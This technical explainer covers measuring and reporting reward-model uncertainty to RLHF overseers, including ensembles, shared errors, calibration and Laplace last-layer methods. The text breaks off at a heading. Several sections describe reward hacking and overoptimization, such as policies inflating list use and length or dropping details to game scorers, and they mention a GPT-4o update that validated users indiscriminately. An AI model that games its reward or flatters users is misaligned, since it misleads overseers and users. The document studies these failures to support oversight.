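# Reporting Reward Model Uncertainty to Overseers in Forms They Can Act On

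## What a reward model is and what it can be uncertain about

A reward model is a model trained on human judgments to score responses to prompts. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where it replaces a person who would otherwise have to grade every response produced during training. They collect a limited number of human judgments, fit the reward model to them, and then train the language model, known as the policy, to write responses that score highly. Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further, by sampling several responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

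A reward model usually outputs one number. It can give a score of 3.2 both to a response much like thousands in its training data and to a response unlike any of them, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. An uncertainty estimate is meant to distinguish them. Whether the estimate is worth providing depends on what the score measures, how it can be wrong, and what the people overseeing the training could do with the information.

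### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is comparisons. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. Grades for single responses would make the learning problem simpler, but good ones are scarcer than comparisons, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. To get from picks to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the preference probability, the estimated chance that a human judge would prefer A to B, as

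$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95.

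Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, gives the standard loss for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, so a choice the model gave a low probability changes its weights more. The model is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer, which predicts words, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. Scoring is fast because it takes one pass through the network.

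### Reward models beside other judges in 2026

The main argument for these models is now their speed, because developers have alternatives. When a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers use the program. For open-ended tasks, many now use a language model as a judge, often with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that the judge grades one by one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes dropping conventional reward models altogether and, for tasks that are hard to check, using a generative reward model, which is guided by rubrics and writes out an evaluation before it scores. *GLM-5* (2026) instead describes combining fixed rules, learned reward models and generative ones. It explains that rules are precise but narrow, while generative models are harder to exploit but give more variable scores.

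The accuracy gap can be large. Xu and colleagues report results on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a model notices small differences in content between two responses when style favors the worse one. A leading conventional reward model ranked 46.6% of pairs correctly, worse than a coin flip, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, acting as judge, ranked 78.9% correctly. But the judge had to generate a long chain of reasoning for each verdict, which Xu and colleagues consider too slow for scoring every response in a training run. The reward model dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, and the test is deliberately hard. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that on familiar material, conventional reward models often perform well and take little compute.

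Switching to a model judge does not remove uncertainty either. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric scores depend heavily on the quality of the grader, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes the spread among several model judges in the training reward.

### The constant that comparisons cannot fix

A reward model's scores have a peculiarity that anyone measuring their uncertainty has to deal with first. Take any quantity $s(x)$ that depends on the prompt and not on the response, and add it to every score for that prompt. The gap between two responses becomes

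$$\big(r(x,A) + s(x)\big) - \big(r(x,B) + s(x)\big) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels. The training loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is unchanged too. Xu and colleagues conclude that even with unlimited comparisons, training cannot determine which of these equivalent sets of scores is right. Two training runs may therefore give scores that differ by a constant for the same prompt, even when their preference probabilities are identical.

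Suppose three reward models score the same two responses:

| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Preference probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Model 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

All three models score A exactly 1 higher than B, so the standard deviation of 3 in A's scores overstates the uncertainty about which response is better. Building a separate interval for each response overstates it further. One standard deviation either side of the mean gives A a range from −1 to 5 and B a range from −2 to 4. *RewardUQ* defines its bounds on preference by combining the extremes of such ranges, which here puts the preference probability anywhere between 0.007 and 0.999, even though every model's scores give 0.73.

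Agreement on one response's score can also hide disagreement about which response is better. If three models score the pair (A, B) as (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3), all three give A a score of 2, but the first ranks A higher, the second scores them equally, and the third ranks B higher.

There are two ways to remove this false spread. *RewardUQ* adds a training penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. If the scores were fully centred, all three models in the table would give (0.5, −0.5). Xu and colleagues instead train a model that reads both responses together and outputs the gap directly, which leaves no constant to vary. Policy training often hides the problem, because several common algorithms compare responses to the same prompt, which also cancels the constant. The problem matters when someone shows a person the spread of raw scores as a measure of uncertainty.

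### Four sources of doubt

Doubt about the gap can be real, and it helps to split it in two. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more or better training data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty stays however much data one collects, because judges themselves disagree or err. *RewardUQ* gives the usual decomposition, in which $Y$ is the rater's choice (1 for A, 0 for B) and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, about which one is unsure:

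$$\mathrm{Var}[Y] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

If two equally plausible reward models both give a preference probability of 0.5, the total variance is 0.25. All of it is aleatoric, because under both models either option is equally likely to be preferred. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average and total variance are unchanged, but 0.16 of the variance is epistemic and only 0.09 is aleatoric. At least one model is badly wrong, and more data could show which. An overseer who sees only the average cannot tell these cases apart.

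**Too little data.** Reward models typically learn from hundreds of thousands of comparisons, far less data than the text used to train a language model, although *RewardUQ* mentions one series trained on about 26 million. With so few comparisons, many different reward models fit the data about equally well. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models independently on the same dataset with identical settings and found that they gave different scores to the same response. This finding is suggestive, but the arbitrary constant affects scores for a single response, so the spread may overstate how far the ten models disagreed about preferences. Collecting more labels of the same kind resolves this type of uncertainty.

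**Disagreement among judges.** Raters disagree partly because they make mistakes, get tired and apply instructions differently, and partly because they want different things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, a thousand more labels will measure the split more precisely but won't change it. Better instructions would remove some of the error, and information about who is judging, or in what setting, might explain some of the split. More labels can't settle the remaining disagreement, because that requires deciding whose preference should count.

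**A wrong model of preference.** Bradley-Terry assumes that one number per response captures everything that matters to the choice. This has testable consequences. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, each score gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A must beat C with probability 0.88. *Lecture 8* of researcher Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF lists ways that real preferences can violate the assumption. They drift during labelling, depend on framing, are sometimes circular when the choice is complex, and have several dimensions that the score reduces to one. Some researchers give each rater a separate reliability parameter, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) objects that this still reduces a rater to a single number, fixed across all contexts. Correcting the error takes a different model.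 More labels do not help and can mislead, because models that share the same wrong assumption converge on the same wrong answer as data accumulates, so their disagreement shrinks while the error remains.

**Responses unlike the training data.** A reward model may have been trained on plenty of data but none similar to the response it is scoring. Xu and colleagues trained a model on one set of comparisons and tested it on two benchmarks built from other material. Its uncertainty estimates were higher on the unfamiliar material, and its accuracy fell as its uncertainty rose. More labels would resolve this uncertainty only if they covered the new kind of response. In RLHF, new kinds keep appearing because training changes the policy, which then writes responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

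Estimation methods mostly try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from scarce or unfamiliar data. Researchers disagree about how to model the remaining uncertainty. *RewardUQ* follows the common assumption that each response has a definite true score and that all the randomness lies in the rater's choice, so any spread in the score is epistemic by definition. Others treat the score itself as noisy, in which case more noise flattens the sigmoid and moves every preference probability toward 0.5. The same reported spread can therefore mean that more data is needed or that people differ, depending on the method.

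### Calibration

A reward model's stated probabilities are informative only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Suppose a reward model gives its favoured response a preference probability of 0.8 in each of 100 comparisons. The model is well calibrated at that level if human judges choose the favoured response in about 80 of them, and overconfident if they choose it in 65.

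A reward model can be well calibrated without being useful. If the order of the responses is shuffled, a model that answers 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which response is better. Average accuracy can also conceal differences between kinds of pairs. The 80 correct cases might consist of 48 out of 50 familiar pairs and 32 out of 50 unfamiliar ones, in which case a reviewer who trusted the figure of 0.8 on an unfamiliar pair would be relying on a model that is right 64% of the time. The calibration measures discussed with the tests of the estimates share this weakness because they depend on the data used to compute them.

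### Overoptimization

Calibration on a fixed set of pairs is also a poor guide to what happens once a policy starts to train against the scores. Overoptimization means training a policy so far that the quality of its responses falls while its reward score keeps rising. If a reward model scores a hundred equally good responses with some random error, the top scorer is the one with the largest error in its favour. A policy trained to score highly makes that selection repeatedly, so it drifts toward responses that the reward model overrates. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its task, whereas an overoptimized policy does become better at earning reward, but the reward was the wrong target.

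Measuring this with people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022) by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of humans. They used it to label the data for a second reward model, then tracked the gold score as they optimized against the second model. The decline also occurs with newer judges. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a specially trained judge that reasons before giving its verdict reached a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained against the untrained version of the judge was at 542. The trained judge produced the higher peak, but that advantage was lost as training continued. Remedies that use uncertainty estimates try to lower the reward or stop training before the decline begins.

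### The overseers and their decisions

An overseer is a person who acts on reward model output. Three roles matter here, and they can do different things.

A rater compares responses and produces the labels. A rater who can see the reward model's ranking also decides whether to rely on it and how much time to spend on the pair. A reviewer checks individual judgments the reward model has made and can accept each one, overturn it, or pass it to a specialist or a stronger model. The training lead, who runs or approves the training, decides which labels to buy, whether to continue, change or stop a run, and whether the result is fit to release.

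These decisions call for different information. A training lead choosing what to label needs to know where data is scarce. If the uncertainty figure mixes scarcity with disagreement between people, the lead will spend money labeling pairs that people will keep disagreeing about. Xu and colleagues make the same point about a reviewer deciding whether to pass a case to a stronger judge, which may help where the reward model lacks data but probably not where people disagree. For a release decision, the state of the whole training run matters more than any single pair. In April 2025 OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. It is unknown whether an uncertainty estimate would have changed the decision to ship.

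An uncertainty estimate is useful if it improves one of these decisions. This is a harder test than statistical accuracy, and much of the research does not apply it. *RewardUQ*, for instance, deliberately assesses the estimates apart from any training run. The standard deviation of 3 in the table above fails the test. A training lead who acted on it would pay for new labels because of a constant that has no bearing on which response people prefer.

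## Estimating uncertainty from disagreement among several reward models

The most common way to find out how far to trust a reward model is to train several, called the members of an ensemble, and see where they disagree. Members trained on the same data with small variations should agree on a comparison if the data settles it and scatter if it doesn't. The scatter estimates only epistemic uncertainty.

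### Computing the spread

A typical recipe comes from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They fine-tune five copies of one pretrained model on the same comparisons with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training data. All $K$ members then score the same responses. For a prompt $x$ and responses A and B, take each member's score gap, then the mean and standard deviation of the gaps:

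$$g_k = r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B), \qquad \bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(g_k-\bar g)^2}$$

Suppose five reward models score responses A and B, and the gaps (A's reward minus B's) are 1.4, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8 and −0.2. The mean gap is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.60. Converted to probabilities that A is preferred, the gaps range from 0.45 to 0.80, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.14. Four models score A higher, and one scores B slightly higher.

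*RewardUQ* applies the same two formulas to the scores of single responses, after centring them so that the arbitrary constant in each member's scores does not count as disagreement. The centring penalty comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), which points out that the median or minimum across members is meaningless without it. *RewardUQ* warns that practitioners often skip centring.

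The spread of gaps is still safer than the spread of centred scores, because offsets always cancel in the gap. The penalty is weak (Eisenstein and colleagues give it a weight of 0.01) and acts only on training prompts, so some offset can survive in the centred scores on new prompts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that putting all members on a common overall scale does not reliably remove these offsets either.

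The second reason is that members' scores for A and B tend to move together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathrm{Var}(r_A) + \mathrm{Var}(r_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_B)$$

If one member of the ensemble rewards a formal tone more than the others do, it will give two formal answers higher scores, with little effect on which one it ranks higher. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 across members and the two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.45. Someone who saw only the two separate spreads and assumed the scores were independent would calculate 1.41. One can estimate the uncertainty for a single response by measuring how much the difference between its score and that of a fixed reference answer to the same prompt varies across members.

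### How many members

A standard deviation computed from five numbers is itself very uncertain. If the members' gaps follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the estimated variance $s^2$ has a standard error of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$. The relative error is therefore

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(s^2)}{\sigma^2} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) give the figure of 71% for five-member ensembles in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* and note that ensembles typically have three to ten members.

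| Members | Relative error of the estimated variance |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 47% |
| 20 | 32% |
| 42 | 22% |
| 201 | 10% |

In the example above, the estimated standard deviation was 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 1.74 for the true value. A reviewer who sorts responses by such estimates is partly sorting by noise. If the members' true spread is the same on two responses and their errors on the two are unrelated, the larger estimated variance will be more than six times the smaller about one time in ten. Averages over thousands of responses are steadier, so a small ensemble is more useful to a training lead watching a whole run than to a reviewer deciding about one response.

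Adding reward models to the ensemble only gives a more precise estimate of how much models built in a given way disagree. Whether that disagreement is close to their actual error depends on how they were built.

### Ways to make members differ

| What differs | What to train | Cost of scoring a response |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | $K$ language models from scratch, then $K$ reward models | $K$ full passes |
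| Fine-tuning seed | $K$ reward models from one base | $K$ full passes |
| Resampled data | $K$ reward models from one base | $K$ full passes |
| LoRA adapter | $K$ small add-ons to one frozen base | $K$ full passes, one stored copy of the base |
| Output head | $K$ small heads on one frozen base | One full pass and $K$ small ones |
| Dropout mask | One model | One full pass and $K$ final layers |

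Separate pretraining runs cost by far the most, and few developers would pay for them just to estimate uncertainty. Fine-tuning one base model several times is much cheaper, which is partly why it appealed to Coste and colleagues.

Resampling gives each ensemble member a different random selection of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, counted each comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability, so each member trained on about half of the data. This makes the members more varied, but training on less data also makes each one worse, so Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset. Gleave and Irving found slightly better uncertainty estimates with resampling, but the difference was not statistically significant.

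Methods that use fewer computing resources share more of the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the base model's weights fixed and trains small matrices that modify its layers. *RewardUQ* used eight such adapters. It also tested 20 small heads, each a two-layer network that takes the same fixed representation of the response as input. The data does not force the heads to differ, so the training loss includes a term that pulls each head toward its own random starting point. How much the heads' scores differ therefore depends partly on how heavily the developer weights that term. If the shared representation does not encode a factual error, none of the heads' scores can reflect it. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on merging reward models, cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles protected better against overoptimization than ensembles of linear heads.

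Dropout turns off a random part of a network's internal signals, normally only during training. Leaving it on while scoring produces a slightly different score each time, and the spread of those scores is the uncertainty estimate. *RewardUQ* applied 20 random masks just before the final layer. Scoring this way takes little compute, but the paper's dropout version fine-tuned the whole model. Because of the compute required, *RewardUQ* tested both dropout and LoRA only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, compared with up to 32 billion for heads.

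Some papers average the weights of several reward models into one model. This can make scores more robust, but it leaves only one model, so there is no disagreement to report.

### Whether disagreement tracks error

Gleave and Irving tested the idea on reward models for summaries of Reddit posts, using a base model with 417 million parameters for most experiments. They first used disagreement to choose which comparisons to label. From each random batch of 16 comparisons, they picked the one on which the ensemble members' preference probabilities varied most, until they had 4,096 labels. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on comparisons picked at random.

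That failure could have had other causes, such as a dataset in which all comparisons are about equally informative, so the researchers built a test in which they knew the right answer. They trained one model on all the human labels, treated its preference probabilities as the truth, and trained an ensemble on new labels sampled from those probabilities. They could then compare the ensemble's disagreement on each pair with its actual error, the distance between its predicted probabilities and the true ones. The rank correlation between disagreement and error (1 if the two orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. At best, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

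The improvement with ensemble size is consistent with sampling error. But with 42 members, the variance estimate is off by only about 22%, so sampling error can't explain most of the remaining shortfall. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because all had started from the same pretrained model. The average of the members' probabilities was still well calibrated. An overseer could have trusted the ensemble's 70% predictions on average but had little idea which of its judgments were wrong. The experiment covered one task and models that are tiny by current standards, so the exact correlation may not hold for other tasks or larger models.

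### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

To test that suspicion, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

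The differences between the reward models appeared when each was used to select the summary it scored highest out of 64, and the other models then scored that summary. The largest models gave their own picks an average score of 2.88. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed gave those picks 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Two models with the same pretraining chose the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining. Models with the same pretraining also shared some of the errors that inflated a summary's score.

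The same pattern held for ensembles of five that averaged their members' scores. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original policy:

| Chooser | Win rate, summaries (best of 64) | Win rate, helpful dialogue (best of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' mistakes. When a separate language model judged the responses, the ensembles still beat single models on both tasks, but ensembles with different pretraining seeds significantly outperformed those with different fine-tuning seeds only on summaries. These win rates measure the quality of the chosen responses. They are evidence that diversity among reward models helps, but they don't show how well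 the spread of their scores predicts error.

Even the more diverse ensembles missed errors that their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the human comparison data to roughly half. Summaries doubled in length. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers, leaving fewer details that could be wrong. Policies trained on individual members drifted in the same directions as the one trained on the ensemble, so disagreement among members didn't usefully signal the drift. Their explanation is that members differ most near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but can all extend the same wrong pattern far from that data.

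### Errors that every member shares

A simple model from Afrin and Shihab makes the problem exact. Split each member's error into a part $c$ that all members share and a part $u_k$ of its own, with the parts independent of each other. Using the sample variance $s^2$ from above, now for scores without prompt offsets:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2] = \mathrm{Var}(u)$$

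The second formula omits the shared part, $c$. If $\mathrm{Var}(c)$ is 1 and $\mathrm{Var}(u)$ is 0.25, the spread among five members will be about 0.5, while the typical error of their average is about 1.02. With a thousand members, the spread would still be 0.5 and the error 1.00. Conversely, members with large, unrelated errors disagree a lot, but their average can be quite accurate.

No statistic computed from the scores alone can recover the part of the error that all members share. Suppose every member overrates long answers by one point. Their scores would be the same if they had no such error and long answers really were one point better. Afrin and Shihab give a general proof that detecting a shared error requires outside evidence of quality or additional assumptions.

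With trusted labels, one can measure how much the members' errors overlap. If the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, then

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

is the number of independent members whose average would have the same error variance. As $K$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.4 even an unlimited number of members is worth only 2.5.

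Most recent measurements come from panels of language models prompted to act as judges, which differ from trained reward models but have the same problem of correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labeled by 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

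The majority verdict was still more reliable when the judges agreed, matching the human majority on 90.9% of the questions where they were unanimous, compared with 72.0% of all questions. But independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. A reviewer who assumed the judges were independent would therefore expect one unanimous verdict in ten thousand to be wrong, when the actual rate was one in eleven.

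### Attempts at repair

Evidence is mixed on whether using different models as ensemble members reduces the errors they share. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labeling e-commerce data, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, although the panel outperformed each individual judge. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap between families than within them on one dataset but not on another. Their ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the prompt style had no measurable effect on the overlap, and adding a second training seed of one judge added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges.

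Using more accurate judges did not make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91% to 93% of pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of frontier models and those of smaller open models was much lower, at 0.07. Adding five open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the equivalent number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Adding a weak model can make disagreement more informative but the verdict less accurate, so it may be better to use that model to flag uncertainty and leave it out of the score.

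Weighting the votes more cleverly has achieved little. Kohli found that established methods, even when given the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. Afrin and Shihab compared five alternatives with a plain average of five scorers on school mathematics problems, and none chose reliably better answers. The plain average improved on single scorers by 2.8 percentage points. The test was narrow because the model writing the answers solved only 3% of the problems.

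Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule before applying it to new data. One of their rules discounts agreement among judges whose errors are correlated. Another counts only support from judges outside a group known to fail together. Neither works best everywhere, and when they used 100 labeled examples per dataset to choose a rule, they chose plain majority voting for all eight outside datasets. They also warn against relying on the average correlation alone, because if a minority of judges starts failing together, the measured correlation can fall while majority verdicts get worse.

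The labels used to measure error have to be good, because an error in them looks like an error that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four scorers were worth about 1.5 independent ones, but they measured error against another learned model, so the true figure may be higher. To correct for this, they propose using two reference measures with unrelated errors. Their two candidates had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one was a poor guide to quality on open-ended prompts, where developers most need reward models. They also derived a bound on how wrong the selected answer could be, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

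Most teams can make a more modest use of labels by grouping a few hundred labeled comparisons by how strongly the ensemble members agree, then recording how often the ensemble is right in each group. An overseer can then read "all five agree" as a measured accuracy, like the 90.9% above, rather than as near certainty. The rate holds only for responses like the labeled ones. Labels collected before training, when 8% of answers were lists, would be weak evidence of the ensemble's accuracy on a policy that writes lists half the time, so teams need to label new responses as the policy changes.

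## Estimating uncertainty with a Bayesian output layer

A Bayesian output layer needs only one reward model, unlike an ensemble. The developer keeps the trained network and calculates how much its last layer's weights could change without making the model fit the human comparisons noticeably worse. If those changes would alter a score a lot, the score is uncertain.

### From comparisons to a spread

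The network turns a prompt and response into an embedding $z$, a list of often several thousand numbers. A linear head multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, so the score is $r = \theta^\top z$. The derivation treats the embedding as fixed and the weights $\theta$ as unknown.

It starts from a prior, a statement of which weights are plausible before any data. *RewardUQ* gives each weight a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ holds the weights closer to zero. The comparisons then enter through the usual Bradley-Terry loss. For comparison $i$, let $d_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-$ be the embedding of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The most probable weights, $\hat\theta$, minimize

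$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top d_i) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The exact distribution of the weights given the data has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces the loss near its minimum with a quadratic bowl:

$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The first-order term vanishes because the slope at the minimum is zero. A quadratic loss corresponds to a normal distribution, here with mean $\hat\theta$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Where the bowl is steep, the data pin the weights down, and where it is flat, many weights fit about equally well. Differentiating the loss twice gives the matrix, and the spread of the score follows because the score is linear in the weights:

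$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's preference probability for the chosen response. A comparison has weight 0.25 when the model gives both responses equal probability ($p_i = 0.5$), and weight 0.05 when $p_i = 0.95$.

*RewardUQ* drops these weights so that a developer can add new comparisons to $H$ without recomputing the whole sum. Since no weight exceeds 0.25, dropping them makes each comparison count at least four times as much as it should, which at least halves the spread where the data outweigh the prior. *RewardUQ* multiplies $u$ by a scaling factor, which can correct its overall size but can't restore the distinction between ambiguous and clear comparisons.

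Restricting the calculation to the last layer makes it feasible. If $H$ covered all the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes a head with about 512 weights, for which $H$ has about 262,000 entries.

### Finding the missing comparisons

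Suppose the embedding has only two features and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we set $\lambda = 1$ and drop the weights, this matrix could come from 99 comparisons in which the responses differed by one unit in the first feature and 3 in which they differed by one unit in the second. The uncertainty is $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ for $z = (1, 0)$ and $\sqrt{9/4} = 1.5$ for $z = (0, 3)$.

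A training lead can use these numbers to decide which comparisons to buy. Another hundred comparisons of responses that differ only in the first feature would leave the uncertainty at 1.5. Twelve comparisons of responses that differ by one unit in the second feature would raise the 4 to 16 and halve the uncertainty to 0.75. In the unweighted version, the lead can calculate this before paying for any labels, because $H$ depends only on which responses people compare. Real embedding features have no names, but a developer can find the directions in which $H$ is smallest and read the pairs of responses that differ most along them.

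Persistent disagreement among raters does not keep this figure high, but twelve careless labels reduce it exactly as much as twelve careful ones.

Cercola and colleagues tested whether such estimates help choose comparisons. They trained a reward model built on a 70-million-parameter language model, using another reward model in place of a human judge. After 1,400 comparisons, accuracy on new pairs was 56.1% when responses were sampled randomly, 59.6% when the second response in each pair was chosen to maximize the variance of the preference probability, and 59.3% when it was chosen to be a likely winner. With 3,500 comparisons, the accuracies were 54.9%, 58.7% and 63.5% respectively, from a single run. Both non-random methods used uncertainty to some extent, because they picked the first response using weights sampled from the Laplace distribution, but the largest gain came from favoring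 a likely winner at 3,500 comparisons. The result is more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's failure with ensembles, though the accuracies are close to chance and no people supplied labels.

### Features that belong to the prompt

The constant that comparisons cannot fix reappears inside $H$. Split the embedding into features $a(x,y)$ that depend on the response and features $c(x)$ that depend only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison have the same prompt, so

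$$d = \big(a(x,A) - a(x,B),\; c(x) - c(x)\big) = \big(a(x,A) - a(x,B),\; 0\big)$$

The prompt features cancel in every comparison, so only the prior constrains their weights. The squared uncertainty of a single response therefore includes a term $\lVert c(x)\rVert^2/\lambda$ that no comparison can reduce.

Adding such a feature to the example gives $H$ the diagonal entries 100, 4 and 1. If A is $(1, 0, 5)$, B is $(0, 0, 5)$ and the first weight is 2, the score gap is 2 and the preference probability is 0.88. Each score on its own has an uncertainty of 5.0, nearly all of it from the prompt. *RewardUQ* combines the extremes of the two scores' ranges, which here gives preference probabilities from 0.0003 to 0.99999.

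As with ensembles, the remedy is to compute the uncertainty of the gap directly:

$$u_{AB} = \sqrt{(z_A - z_B)^\top H^{-1} (z_A - z_B)}$$

This gives 0.1, and one standard deviation either way puts the preference probability between 0.87 and 0.89. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the equivalent for a group of responses by subtracting the group's average embedding from each. They also convert the spread into the probability that a ranking would reverse, which for a pair is $\Phi(-|\text{gap}|/u_{AB})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap of 1 and a spread of 1.5, this probability is about one in four.

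Building the matrix from single responses causes the opposite error. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) sums $zz^\top$ over every response in the training data instead of $dd^\top$ over the pairs. Suppose the data holds 100 comparisons, each between two formal answers, with formality recorded as 1 in both. The sum for that feature is 200, so with $\lambda = 1$ a formal answer and an informal one that differ by one unit get a spread of 0.07. The matrix built from differences gives a spread of 1, because no rater chose between a formal answer and an informal one. In a synthetic test, the paper's estimate still tracked the divergence between the learned reward and the true one, so it can be informative despite this error.

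Computing either matrix requires the comparisons used to train the reward model. Ono and colleagues point out that developers using someone else's model often don't have those comparisons.

### A layer that responds to distance

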